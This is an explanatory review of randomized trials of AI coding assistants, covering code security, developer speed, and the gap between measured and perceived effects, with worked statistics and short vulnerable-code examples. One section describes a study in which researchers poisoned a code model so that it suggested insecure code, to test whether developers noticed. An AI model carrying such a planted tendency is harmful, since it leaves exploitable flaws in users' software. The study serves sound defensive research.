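# Randomized trials of AI coding assistants: code security, speed and what developers believe about both

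## How a trial can compare what developers do with what they believe

AI coding assistants use language models to write or change computer code. Since 2022, researchers have tested them in randomized trials, where chance decides which people or tasks get the assistant. In a 2022 Stanford experiment, participants with an assistant wrote less secure code on most tasks than participants without one, but rated their code as more secure than the others rated theirs (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*). In a 2025 trial by METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20% (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

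Both findings compare a measurement with a belief. How strong this evidence is depends on how the researchers assigned the assistant, what they scored, and what they asked people to report.

### Assigning people or assigning tasks

Programmers who use an AI assistant may finish sooner than those who don't because they are better programmers or because they use it on easier jobs. If the assistant is assigned at random, such differences between the groups arise only by chance, and statisticians can estimate how much chance is likely to matter. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, argues for random assignment because AI use and good performance can occur together in an organization without one causing the other.

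Perry and colleagues recruited 54 people and randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant, at a ratio of about two to one. After exclusions, the AI group had 33 people and the control group had 14. This design is simple because each person works in one way throughout, but its results are noisy because programmers differ so much from each other. The participants ranged from students with a year of programming experience to someone with 48 years, and each person in the control group accounted for about 7 percentage points of any percentage reported for that group.

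Becker and colleagues randomized tasks rather than developers. Sixteen developers listed real tasks they wanted to do on software they already worked on. For nearly all of these tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. The developers completed 246 tasks. Because each developer worked under both conditions, differences in speed between developers largely cancel out, so a small number of people can provide a fairly precise answer.

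The drawback is that developers choose which tasks to list, knowing that a coin flip may bar them from using AI. When METR (2026) surveyed the developers in a later trial of the same design, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. Holding a task back before the coin flip leaves the comparison fair for the tasks that remain, but the missing tasks are probably the ones on which AI helps most. Dropping a task after the flip is worse, because the AI and non-AI tasks then differ for a reason other than chance.

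METR has considered randomizing developers rather than tasks. This would ease the problem of withheld tasks, but it would make a real effect harder to detect. It would also probably deter even more developers from taking part, because each would risk having to do all their work without AI.

Random assignment also fails if participants ignore it. Becker and colleagues checked their screen recordings and found AI use in 3 of 54 tasks where it was not allowed, too few to explain their result.

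### Scoring security

A vulnerability is a flaw in code that an attacker can exploit. One of the Stanford tasks invites a famous one. It asks for a JavaScript function that adds a student's name and age to a database, and databases of this kind take their commands in a language called SQL. Here are two ways to write the central line:

```javascript
// Joins the user's text into the command: vulnerable
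db.query("INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES ('" + name + "', " + age + ")");

// Prepared statement: fixed command, values sent separately
db.execute("INSERT INTO STUDENTS (NAME, AGE) VALUES (?, ?)", [name, age]);
```

Both lines do the same thing with an ordinary name. But suppose someone enters `Ann', 99) -- x` as their name. In the joined version, the quotation mark after "Ann" ends the name early, 99 becomes the age, and the two hyphens turn the rest of the line into a comment that the database ignores. Changing a command through input like this is called SQL injection, and an attacker can use it to steal, change or delete records. In the prepared statement, the database treats the whole string as a name.

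Two of the Stanford researchers first listed the mistakes in every solution and ranked them by severity. They used this list to define "secure", "partially secure" and "insecure" for each task. On a task about restricting access to a single folder, for instance, an answer was partially secure if it blocked only one of two known ways to get outside the folder. Two raters then classified each solution. Perry and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For security, it ranged from 0.68 to 0.88 across the tasks, which is good, though the ratings still involved judgment. For one analysis, the researchers had to reduce the scale to secure or insecure. They counted partially secure answers as secure on the encryption task and insecure on the message-signing task, because the flaws differed in severity.

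Human raters are slow, and two common substitutes are language models and static analysis tools, which scan code for known patterns without running it. Egli and Balebako (2026) note in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* that a language model acting as judge may hallucinate, and that static analysis tools miss context and reflect the biases of whoever wrote their rules. They also recommend checking that code works before scoring its security, since a blank answer contains no vulnerabilities. Studies differ in these choices, which is one reason to be careful when comparing the percentage of insecure answers across trials.

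### Scoring speed

For speed, Becker and colleagues estimate the percentage change in the time that a task takes:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A result of −50% means tasks take half as long with AI, and +19% means they take 19% longer. The time covers active work from first reading the task until the code is ready to merge into the project. This includes fixes after another developer's review, so a developer gains nothing by handing in sloppy work quickly.

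Some tasks take much longer than others, and random assignment may put more of the hard ones in one condition. So before the coin flip, the developers estimated how long each task would take them without AI, and the researchers used these forecasts as a measure of difficulty. The raw averages give a slowdown of 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks were slightly harder (an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106), and the 19% figure accounts for this.

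Other field studies have counted lines of code, commits (saved changes) or pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project). These are easier to collect, but an assistant can raise all three counts without getting any more work done. It may produce wordier code that does the same job, or developers may split one change into several. In the METR trial, for example, developers wrote 47% more code relative to the forecast size of the task when they could use AI. That difference could well be luck, but counting lines would have suggested a productivity gain even though developers took longer with AI. Defining each task before randomly assigning whether AI is allowed removes much of this problem.

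Time is a narrow measure of productivity. Some developers in the later trial told METR that how much documentation or how many tests they produced depended on whether they could use AI.

### Three kinds of self-report

A self-report is anything that participants say about their own work, and the trials rely on three rather different kinds.

The simplest kind of evidence is a record of what happened, such as the number of minutes spent on a task. Becker and colleagues calculated the 19% slowdown from times the developers logged themselves. People can forget or round off their times, but researchers can check the logs against screen recordings. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the logged times and 25% by the length of the recordings.

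Quality is harder to judge. After each task, the Stanford participants rated how far they agreed with the statement "I think I solved this task securely". Someone who wrote the joined SQL line and tested it with a few ordinary names would have seen it work every time. To doubt it, they would need to know about injection, in which case they would probably have written the safe line instead. Not knowing about injection leads them both to write the flawed line and to believe it is secure.

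A trial can also ask developers for a counterfactual estimate, a statement about what would have happened without AI. At the end of the METR trial, each developer estimated how much AI had changed the time their tasks took, writing 2 for twice as fast and 0.5 for twice as slow. No developer had done the same task both ways, so each had to compare work they remembered with work they imagined. Accurate time-keeping does not help much with this estimate, since the same developers whose logged minutes matched the recordings got the direction of AI's effect wrong.

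The perception gap is the difference between the effect people report and the effect researchers measure. In the METR trial, developers believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%, but measured time increased by 19%, a gap of 39 percentage points. The gap cannot be calculated this way for the Stanford experiment, because nobody asked participants what their code would have been like without the assistant. That experiment instead compared groups, and participants with the assistant produced worse answers on average but rated them higher on average than participants without it rated theirs.

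Becker and colleagues also collected forecasts before the work began. Developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. The two figures were obtained in somewhat different ways, since the forecast combines two predictions for each task, while the later estimate comes from a single overall answer by each developer. Still, the later estimate differed little from the forecast, even though developers could by then draw on weeks of experience.

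### P-values, intervals and odds

Perry and colleagues report that 36% of the AI group wrote code vulnerable to injection on the SQL task, compared with 7% of the control group, with a p-value of 0.041. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistant had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

Those percentages represent 12 of 33 people against 1 of 14. But in their breakdown of the same answers, the researchers class 21% of the control group as insecure, which would be three people. On this task, insecure means open to injection. With three people instead of one, the same kind of test gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the significance of this result depends on how one classifies two answers.

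An odds ratio compares two groups by their odds, the number of people with a flaw divided by the number without. If 12 people in the AI group have a flaw and 21 do not, while 1 person in the control group has a flaw and 13 do not, the odds ratio is about 7. With three flawed answers in the control group instead of one, it falls to about 2. Researchers often get odds ratios from a logistic regression, which can hold other differences between people constant. When Perry and colleagues adjusted for security classes, student status and years of programming, the odds of a secure SQL answer in the AI group were about 0.4 times those in the control group, with a p-value of 0.28. That result points in the same direction but is weak evidence by itself.

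A confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and the intervals given here are 95% intervals unless stated otherwise. For the METR slowdown of 19%, the interval runs from +2% to +39%. It narrowly excludes zero but includes slowdowns too small for anyone to notice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a much stricter threshold for novel causal claims, a p-value of 0.005, which neither the SQL result nor the METR slowdown would meet.

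### Assistants from 2021 to 2026

In 2021, AI coding assistants worked as autocomplete. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, released Copilot in June of that year. Copilot used the lines around the programmer's cursor to suggest how they might continue. Someone who had typed the opening of a function called `add_two_numbers` might see `return a + b`. Later came chat assistants, where the programmer describes what they want in a separate window and copies the answer into their code. The Stanford participants worked in roughly this way, though with an older model that continued a text rather than holding a conversation.

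An agent carries out several steps by itself, such as searching a project, editing files, running tests and trying again. Developers in the METR trial had an early agent in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and used either that agent or the editor's chat on many of the tasks where AI was allowed. During 2025, agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex spread among open-source developers, and by February 2026 METR put Claude Code's share of all commits on GitHub at about 4%. Agents also make task time harder to measure. Some developers told METR that they worked on something unrelated while the agent was running, and then found it hard to say how long the task had taken.

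Each trial tests the tools available at the time, with particular people doing particular work, so a 2022 result alone is not enough to predict the effects of a 2026 agent.

The best-known early test of code security, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), involved no developers. The researchers wrote 89 incomplete programs, each with a gap that a careless completion would fill with a known type of weakness. They had Copilot suggest up to 25 completions for each program and checked the results by hand or with CodeQL, a scanning tool. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable, and the share was almost the same among the suggestions that Copilot ranked first.

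That number does not measure how often developers using Copilot ship vulnerable code. Pearce and colleagues chose situations in which a vulnerability was likely, and they did not check whether the code worked. The surrounding code also made a large difference. None of Copilot's 18 usable completions was open to SQL injection when they added a safely written SQL function to one of the test programs, but 17 of 18 were when they added an unsafe one. In ordinary work, the developer supplies that surrounding code and then accepts, edits or discards the suggestion. The test also did not include anyone writing the same programs unaided. Developers might have caught most of the flawed suggestions before shipping them, or they might have written just as many flaws on their own.

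## 2022: the Stanford experiment on code security

Pearce and colleagues tested Copilot's suggestions without any developers. *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (gussand, 2026) points out that researchers need real people, tasks where security matters and a control group to find out whether an assistant makes people's finished programs less secure.

Perry and colleagues posted the first version of their paper about the experiment on 7 November 2022. A year later they published a revised version at CCS, a computer security conference. They scored some answers differently in the revision, which changed one of the study's best-known numbers.

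### Participants, tools and tasks

The researchers recruited students at two large US universities and programmers from four companies. To take part, recruits had to work out that a short loop reverses the text "hello world". Seven of the 54 failed this question or quit. Of the 47 who remained, 66% were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% were professionals. The AI group had slightly less programming experience, with a median of four years compared with six in the control group, according to the paper's list of participants. About 30% of each group had taken a security class.

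The AI group used codex-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's Codex models, through a window that the researchers built. Participants could adjust the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Both groups could search the web, so the control group could still read documentation or copy code from a forum. The experiment therefore compares people who had an assistant and the web with people who had only the web.

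Participants had up to two hours. The instructions described the tasks as "security-related programming problems", so they had some warning, but only the task about restricting access to a folder stated a security requirement. A sixth task asked for a function that displays a user's text in the browser. The researchers dropped it as too vague because many participants opened a pop-up box or printed to the console.

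The table shows how Perry and colleagues scored the other five tasks in the final version. Each cell gives the AI group first and the control group second.

| Task | Secure | Partly secure | Insecure | No score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption (Python) | 21% / 43% | 15% / 29% | 52% / 14% | 12% / 14% |
| Signing a message (Python) | 3% / 21% | 61% / 64% | 0% / 0% | 36% / 14% |
| Restricted folder (Python) | 12% / 29% | 12% / 7% | 73% / 50% | 3% / 14% |
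| SQL (JavaScript) | 36% / 50% | – | 36% / 21% | 27% / 29% |
| Number formatting (C) | 21% / 14% | 30% / 29% | 33% / 43% | 15% / 14% |

Most answers without a score were blank, unfinished or broken, or used a library whose security the raters could not determine. They lower a group's share of secure answers even though nobody found a vulnerability in them.

### Encryption

The first task asks for two functions, one that encrypts a string with a given key and one that decrypts it. Lecture slides by Perry and colleagues show what the assistant returned when someone entered the task word for word. It was equivalent to this:

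```python
def encrypt(text, key):
    out = ""
    for i, letter in enumerate(text):
        out += chr(ord(letter) ^ ord(key[i % len(key)]))
    return out
```

The function turns each letter into a number and combines it with a letter of the key using XOR, an operation that undoes itself when repeated. If the letter is "A" (65) and the key letter is "k" (107), the result is 42, and combining 42 with 107 gives 65 again, so anyone who encrypts a message and then decrypts it gets the original back. But combining 42 with 65 gives 107, so an attacker who can guess a few letters of the message can recover the matching letters of the key. Because the key repeats, the attacker can then use those letters to decrypt other parts of the message.

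The researchers call schemes like this trivial ciphers. In the AI group, 36% of participants submitted one that the researchers traced to the assistant, and another 6% submitted one from elsewhere. The AI group was significantly more likely than the control group to use a trivial cipher (p = 0.018) and to write an insecure answer overall (p = 0.017).

Experience did not guarantee a secure answer. The assistant gave the participant with 48 years of programming experience, who had also taken a security class, a function based on AES, a standard and secure cipher. The function did not return the authentication tag, which the recipient needs to check that nobody has altered the message. The participant assumed the tag was unnecessary and submitted the code without it.

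### Signing a message

A digital signature shows that a message comes from the holder of a particular key. The task uses a scheme called ECDSA, which needs a fresh secret number, *k*, for every signature. Anyone who learns *k* can calculate the signing key:

signing key = (*s* × *k* − *h*) ÷ *r*

Here *r* and *s* are the two parts of the signature, *h* is a number computed from the message, and the arithmetic is modulo a fixed public number. An attacker can get everything on the right except *k*, so if *k* comes from a poor source of randomness, the attacker may be able to work out the key. The assistant often chose libraries whose documentation warned that they were insecure. The participants who answered securely either computed *k* from the message and the key by a fixed rule, which needs no randomness, or used a library that the assistant was unlikely to choose.

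One participant, who had 44 years of programming experience but had never taken a security class, received code with a missing import statement. The participant used the error messages to work out which library to import, wrote some tests and submitted the answer after they passed. The tests could show that the function produced valid signatures, but not that it was secure, because a signature made with a guessable number is also valid.

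Perry and colleagues report that 3% of the AI group answered securely, compared with 21% of the control group (p = 0.039). The recordings show participants taking a flawed library from the assistant, but the assistant does not appear to have made the randomness flaw more common, since 61% of the AI group and 64% of the control group had it. The AI group also had many more unscored answers, 12 of 33 compared with 2 of 14. Among the scored answers, 1 of 21 was secure in the AI group and 3 of 12 in the control group, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.125 by Fisher's exact test, explained below).

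### One participant and the restricted folder

The next task asks for a function that opens the file at a given path but refuses to open anything outside a folder called `/safedir`. One participant was a graduate student with 12 years of programming experience and no security class. This person first asked the assistant for a function that takes a path and returns a file, and received one that worked. The participant then added an instruction not to open the file if it was outside `/safedir`. The assistant returned a function that did roughly this, and the participant accepted it:

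```python
def open_file(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

The check compares only the first characters of the path. The path `/safedir/../etc/passwd` passes, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the function opens a list of the computer's user accounts. A symbolic link, a kind of shortcut to another location, causes the same problem. The researchers tested answers with the path `/safedir/b/a.txt`, where `b` was a link to a folder outside `/safedir`. A secure function first canonicalizes the path, or works out where it really leads, and then checks whether that place is inside `/safedir`.

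This participant had explicitly asked for the restriction, and someone who didn't know about symbolic links and `..` in file paths would think the code did exactly what the participant asked.

Only 12% of the AI group wrote a secure answer, compared with 29% of the control group. The AI group was also significantly more likely to mishandle symbolic links (p = 0.019). People who answered securely tended to know about canonicalizing already or to find out about it online. Perry and colleagues suggest in their slides that the control group did better because its members visited the documentation, while people in the AI group relied on the assistant. Half of the control group still wrote insecure answers.

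### SQL and C

On the SQL task, the assistant often inserted the user's text directly into the database command, which leaves the code open to injection. One participant with two years of programming experience first wrote a prompt that did not mention SQL and got nothing useful. In a second prompt, the participant asked for a function that adds the inputs to a table named "Students". The assistant returned a vulnerable function, and the participant copied it.

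For this task, the paper's text gives 7% of the control group's answers as vulnerable, but its breakdown gives 21%. The two figures seem to come from different rounds of scoring. Perry and colleagues classed nine control answers as secure and one as insecure in the first version of the paper, but seven as secure and three as insecure in the final version. The 7% and its p-value are probably left over from the earlier scoring.

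In the C task, participants had to write a function that turns 7000000 into "7,000,000". This took them about 31 minutes, compared with 11 to 14 for each of the other tasks. The assistant often replied in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its output directly. The AI group introduced more integer overflows, a flaw in which a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it. In the example on the slides, the code handles negative numbers by multiplying them by −1. A standard C integer can hold numbers from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest number has no positive counterpart and the multiplication overflows.

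On the C task, insecure answers were slightly more common in the control group (43%) than in the group with the AI assistant (33%). Perry and colleagues describe it as the only task that gives no evidence of harm. *Lost at C* (Sandoval et al., 2023) also found only a small effect on security in C.

Two of the researchers watched the screen recordings to trace the source of each mistake in the AI group. Every type of mistake came from the assistant at least as often as from the participant, and usually more often. On the SQL task, for example, 30% of the AI group had an injection flaw that came from the assistant, and 6% had one from elsewhere. This shows how the flaws entered the code, but not whether the same people would have made them without the assistant.

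### What participants believed

Participants rated their agreement that their own answers were secure from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The AI group's average was higher than the control group's on every task. The first version of the paper breaks these averages down by whether the answer was in fact secure. Each cell again gives the AI group first.

| Task | People with secure answers | People with insecure answers |
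|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 3.11 / 3.43 | 3.50 / 2.00 |
| Signing a message | 5.00 / 3.33 | 3.43 / 3.11 |
| Restricted folder | 3.25 / 3.40 | 3.94 / 3.33 |
| SQL | 3.42 / 2.88 | 2.71 / 2.00 |
| Number formatting | 3.38 / 3.00 | 3.75 / 2.80 |

(Partly secure answers count as secure on some tasks and insecure on others. On the signing task, all the "insecure" answers are partly secure ones.)

In the control group, people with secure answers were more confident than people with insecure answers on all five tasks, though sometimes only slightly. In the AI group, this was true on only two tasks. On the other three, people with insecure answers were more confident. If this pattern is real, the assistant not only raised people's confidence but also made it a worse guide to whether their code was secure.

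These averages, however, come from very few people. Perry and colleagues highlight the insecure encryption answers, where the average rating was 3.5 in the AI group and 2.0 in the control group. At most three people in the control group gave an insecure answer to that task, or two by the final scoring. The control group's 2.0 for insecure SQL answers and the AI group's 5.0 for secure signing answers are each one person's rating.

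The difference between the whole groups is also much smaller than the difference between 3.5 and 2.0. Weighting the averages by the number of answers in each class gives a gap of about 0.3 points on the encryption task and 0.7 on the C task, with the others in between. This is a rough estimate, because some people apparently gave no rating. (No twelve whole numbers have an average of 2.71, the figure for the AI group's twelve insecure SQL answers.)

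The researchers report average ratings for what participants believed, but no significance test or confidence intervals for the difference between the groups. The difference went in the same direction on all five tasks, but the same 47 people rated all five, so a few unusually confident people in one group could have shifted every average. The claim that the assistant made people more confident is therefore weaker than its fame suggests. It is safer to say that the AI group showed no sign of noticing that its code was less secure. Even if both groups had been equally confident, the AI group would have been mistaken on the tasks where its answers were worse.

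People in the AI group also rated how much they trusted the assistant to produce secure code. On every task, those with insecure answers trusted it more. On the folder task, the average rating was 4.0 among people with insecure answers and 1.5 among the four people with secure ones. Distrust may have led people to check the code more carefully, but people who already knew about security may have been both more suspicious and better at the task. One participant, unsure whether a key had to be a prime number, said "I'll trust my AI for now" and planned to test it later.

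### What went with secure answers

Perry and colleagues measured how much each answer in the AI group differed from the assistant's closest output. They found that 87% of secure answers required significant edits. Insecure and partly secure answers ranged from near copies to heavily rewritten code. People with security experience copied the assistant's output less often on most tasks. On the encryption task, they copied 9% of outputs, compared with 22% for people without such experience.

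The participants who did better tended to write prompts that specified the task, supplied the first line of the function they wanted or included smaller helper functions for the assistant to build on. About 62% of users at some point used the assistant's previous output as their next prompt, but this was much less common among the prompts that led to secure answers. One participant did this repeatedly on the signing task and kept the flawed library that the assistant had suggested at the start. Only 1% of all prompts mentioned security or safety.

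On the encryption task, 20% of the people who adjusted the assistant's temperature setting gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who left it alone. The default temperature was zero, at which the model tends to give the same answer to the same prompt, so a higher setting may have helped people get past a bad first suggestion. But people who experiment with settings may simply be better or more careful programmers. Participants were randomly assigned to get the assistant or not, but the findings about how they used it are all correlations within the AI group. These correlations suggest that editing and detailed prompts might help, but testing that would require a trial that assigned those habits at random.

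### How strong the security result is

The final paper's adjusted logistic regression gives a separate p-value for the assistant's effect on each of five tasks. Testing several tasks raises the risk of a false positive, so the researchers use the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with thresholds of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The smallest p-value, 0.018 for encryption, is above its threshold of 0.01. The next smallest, 0.166 for signing, is above even the highest threshold. After the correction, the assistant therefore has no statistically significant effect on any single task.

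A regression on all five tasks together uses more data. Its coefficient for the assistant is −0.63, which means the odds of a secure answer in the AI group were about half those in the control group (*e*^−0.63 ≈ 0.53). The p-value is 0.056, and the standard error implies a confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 0.28 to 1.02, which ranges from serious harm to no effect. The interval is probably too narrow, because answers by the same person tend to resemble each other and the paper describes no adjustment for this. The coefficient for not having taken a security class is almost the same, −0.65.

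Perry and colleagues also compare the groups with chi-squared tests, which do not adjust for background. Most of the significant results that people quote come from these tests. The tests rely on an approximation that is less accurate when counts are small, and the counts here are very small because the control group had only 14 people. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation.

In the published SQL results, 12 of 33 answers in the AI group were vulnerable, compared with 1 of 14 in the control group. If the assistant made no difference, the same 13 people would have written vulnerable code in either group, and random assignment would be like drawing 14 of the 47 names from a hat to form the control group. The probability of drawing none of those 13 people is 0.004, and the probability of drawing exactly one is 0.035. Draws in the other direction that are at least as unlikely as drawing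 exactly one, those with seven or more of the 13 in the control group, add 0.033. The total is about 0.07, compared with 0.04 from the chi-squared test.

The signing result changes in the same way, from 0.039 to about 0.07. For encryption, with 17 insecure answers out of 33 against 2 out of 14, the p-value rises only from 0.017 to 0.024. Fisher's test is known to be cautious in small samples, so 0.07 is not necessarily more accurate than 0.039. But a finding that is significant under one reasonable test and not under another is borderline. In an earlier version of the paper, Perry and colleagues also reported a p-value of 0.1 for the signing answers, using a different test. With the final scoring of the SQL answers, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.5.

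The combined evidence for some harm is still stronger than any one of these numbers. The AI group had a smaller share of secure answers on four of the five tasks, the gap on encryption is large, and the recordings show participants using insecure code from the assistant in their answers. The assistant probably made these participants' code less secure on at least some of the tasks, but how much less is very uncertain, and most of the evidence comes from encryption.

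### What other accounts add

Some of the overstatement starts in the paper's abstract, which says that participants with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code", although the regression that combines all the tasks falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers are more careful about their sample. They note that university students probably do not represent developers who use such tools regularly, and that developers may know more about security and have stronger reasons to test their code. They add that the participants worked under a time limit and that their jobs did not depend on the results.

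Press reports often got these details wrong. ITPro's *Developers more likely to introduce security vulnerabilities in code when using AI* gives 67% and 79% as the shares of people who wrote "correct, secure code" on the encryption task. Those are the shares whose code worked, as Tech Monitor correctly reported. Only 21% and 43% wrote secure code. ITPro also describes the control group as relying only on its own skills, but its members could search the web. According to TechRadar's *AI isn't really helping coders write better or more secure code*, the coders used assistants "such as GitHub Copilot and Facebook InCoder", but the experiment tested neither product.

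Others presented the result as true of AI assistants in general. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure*, quotes the abstract accurately, but his headline doesn't limit the claim to particular assistants, programmers or tasks. A newsletter by kampnotoj, *AI Code Assistants*, calls the answer "unambiguous" and says it remains strong in 2025, though the experiment tested only a model from 2022.

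Academic papers sometimes overstate the finding too. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional software engineers, cites the experiment as a result about "developers" and as a sign that assistants may be changing how developers habitually think about security. Most of the Stanford participants were students, and none used the assistant for more than two hours, which is too short to reveal a change in habits.

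## 2022 to 2024: other security experiments and why they disagreed

Between 2022 and 2024, three more teams studied how programmers work with AI assistants and checked their code for vulnerabilities. One found little effect on security, one found a possible benefit on a hard task, and one found serious harm from an assistant the researchers had tampered with. All the models they used are now out of date.

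### A shopping list in C

For *Lost at C*, a team led by Gustavo Sandoval at New York University asked students to write a shopping-list program in C. The program keeps its items in a linked list, where each item stores the memory address of the next one. The students had two weeks to write 11 functions for tasks such as adding an item, swapping two items and saving the list to a file. The AI group had an autocomplete tool that was modeled on Copilot and ran code-cushman-001, one of OpenAI's Codex models. The tool showed a suggestion in gray when a student stopped typing for three-quarters of a second.

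The researchers randomly divided 105 people into two groups, but only 58 handed in code, 29 from each group. The assistant therefore probably didn't change how many people gave up, but it could have changed who did, for example by helping weaker programmers finish.

Three of the researchers read all the submissions together, without knowing which group each came from. They classed a bug as severe if its type was among the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses listed by MITRE, a US nonprofit organization. One severe bug comes from storing an item's name in the wrong way:

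```c
item->item_name = name;          // stores the address of existing text: vulnerable
item->item_name = strdup(name);  // copies the text and stores the copy's address
```

In the first version, the list and the rest of the program share one piece of text. If the program later releases the memory holding that text for other uses, the list still points to it, and reading the name from the list returns whatever is there by then. Attackers can sometimes use such a bug to take control of a program. A simple test would miss it, because the name is still in memory when the test runs. In the AI group, 24 people had this bug in their final code, and for 17 of them it first appeared in a suggestion.

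To compare the groups, the researchers divided each student's number of severe bugs by their lines of code, then averaged the results within each group. They counted only functions that compiled. When they counted only those that also passed basic tests, the AI group's average was 22% lower than the control group's.

Dividing bugs by lines of code gives wordy code a lower rate even if each function is just as buggy. The paper's figures for individual functions add up to 1.96 severe bugs per compiling function in the AI group and 1.81 in the control group. (The paper reports totals of 2.21 and 2.09, which do not match its rows.) Part of the difference between 1.96 and 1.81 arises because the AI group finished more of the functions that are easy to get wrong. If the AI group had matched the control group's rate on each function, it would have had 426 severe bugs. It had 443, about 4% more.

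### Testing for "not much worse"

When a trial finds no significant difference, the assistant may have no effect, or the trial may be too small to detect one. Researchers often forget the second possibility. *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a paper on comparing hospitals, cites a review of 88 medical reports that investigated whether treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 67% of them, the investigators claimed equivalence after a test found no significant difference.

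Sandoval and colleagues instead used a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. It starts from the assumption that the assistant does do harm:

AI group's rate of severe bugs > 1.10 × control group's rate

A low p-value is evidence against this assumption, so a small, noisy study cannot pass just by finding nothing. Here are three invented results for the change in the bug rate:

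| Confidence interval | Test for a difference | Test for "at most 10% worse" |
|---|---|---|
| −40% to +50% | Not significant | Fails |
| −30% to +8% | Not significant | Passes |
| +2% to +8% | Significant increase | Passes |

The first study is too imprecise to support strong conclusions. The second provides evidence against a large increase in security flaws, which a test for a difference could not provide. In the third, the assistant increases security flaws, but by less than the limit.

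The p-value was 0.04 for functions that compiled and 0.06 for functions that also passed the tests, so the evidence against an increase of more than 10% is borderline. It does not justify the abstract's claim that assistants introduce no new security risks. The researchers borrowed the 10% limit from medical trials because software security has no agreed standard. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) wrongly reports this limit as the measured effect, "only 10% more security bugs".

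Students in the AI group wrote 60% of their code themselves, and that part contained 63% of the bugs. The rest of the code came from AI suggestions, some of them edited. Suggested code had about as many bugs per line as the code students wrote themselves.

### Two tasks with Copilot

Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, asked 25 people, mostly graduate students, to write a sign-in function and code to process a file of transactions, both in C. Each person did one task with Copilot, which was based on Codex, and the other without it. The researchers assigned people to the arrangements in rotation rather than at random.

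Two raters checked each solution for a list of flaw types, 11 for the sign-in task and 12 for the transaction task. (The scanning tool CodeQL had found none of the flaws in their test samples.) They scored each solution as follows:

security score = 100 × (1 − flaw types found ÷ flaw types possible)

On the transaction task, which was harder, the median score was 54 with Copilot and 42 without. On the sign-in task, it was 82 either way. Scores with and without Copilot did not differ significantly on either task (p = 0.36 for transactions and 0.44 for sign-in). The average transaction solution had 5.2 types of flaws with Copilot and 6.0 without, while the average sign-in solution had 2.5 with Copilot and 2.1 without.

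Asare and colleagues suggest that people who struggled with the harder task stopped worrying about security and just wanted a solution, while Copilot's suggestions did not become less secure. They may be right, but the comparison rests on 10 solutions with Copilot and 8 without, too few to show that Copilot made the code more secure. The researchers also excluded solutions that didn't work, so the results leave out the people who struggled most.

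### Assistants altered to suggest insecure code

Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, tested whether developers notice when an assistant suggests insecure code. They altered CodeGen, a Salesforce language model, to suggest insecure code for the study's tasks. Thirty professional developers, in three groups of ten, then did three Python tasks. One group could describe what they wanted and receive a block of code, another got short completions as they typed, and the third had no assistant.

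The researchers looked for four flaws. Each appeared in the answers of 70% to 100% of the developers who requested code, 30% to 80% of those who got completions, and 11% to 90% of those without an assistant. The 90% comes from a database task, where nine of the ten developers without an assistant left their code open to SQL injection. The tenth made the code secure by accident while changing it several times to get rid of errors.

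These numbers suggest that developers often fail to catch insecure code from an assistant, but because of the tampering, they do not measure the harm from ordinary assistants. Twelve of the thirty developers worked in cybersecurity, and those who had an assistant were no better at catching insecure code than the others. Oh and colleagues had also surveyed 238 people, about 90% of them students, on why they trusted or distrusted such tools. Most cited whether the code worked, and only three mentioned security as a reason for distrust.

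### Why the results differ

| | Perry and colleagues | *Lost at C* | Asare and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | codex-davinci-002 | code-cushman-001 | Copilot (Codex) | Altered CodeGen |
| People analyzed | 47 | 58 | 25 | 30 |
| Language | Python, JavaScript, C | C | C | Python |
| Form of assistant | Separate window | Autocomplete | Autocomplete | Requests or completions |
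| Security mentioned to participants | At the start | At recruitment | In the instructions | Deliberately not |
| Participants rated their code's security | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Programming language may explain the disagreement. Perry and colleagues found signs of harm in Python and JavaScript but not in C, and the two other studies of ordinary assistants used only C. The reason may be that people write so many bugs in C on their own. The control group in *Lost at C* averaged nearly two severe bugs per function, so a flawed suggestion often replaced code that would have been flawed anyway. Copilot's own suggestions were not safer in C. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) reports that in the 2021 test of Copilot without developers, about 50% of the C programs were vulnerable, compared with 39% of the Python programs. The C task in Perry and colleagues' study provides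 little evidence because no participant copied the assistant's output directly.

Differences in the type of task are a better-supported explanation for the disagreement. On the Stanford encryption and signing tasks, security depended partly on choosing a good library, and the assistant often chose a bad one. The linked-list task didn't require choosing a library. Its most common bug was failing to check for a null pointer, and students made that mistake with or without an assistant.

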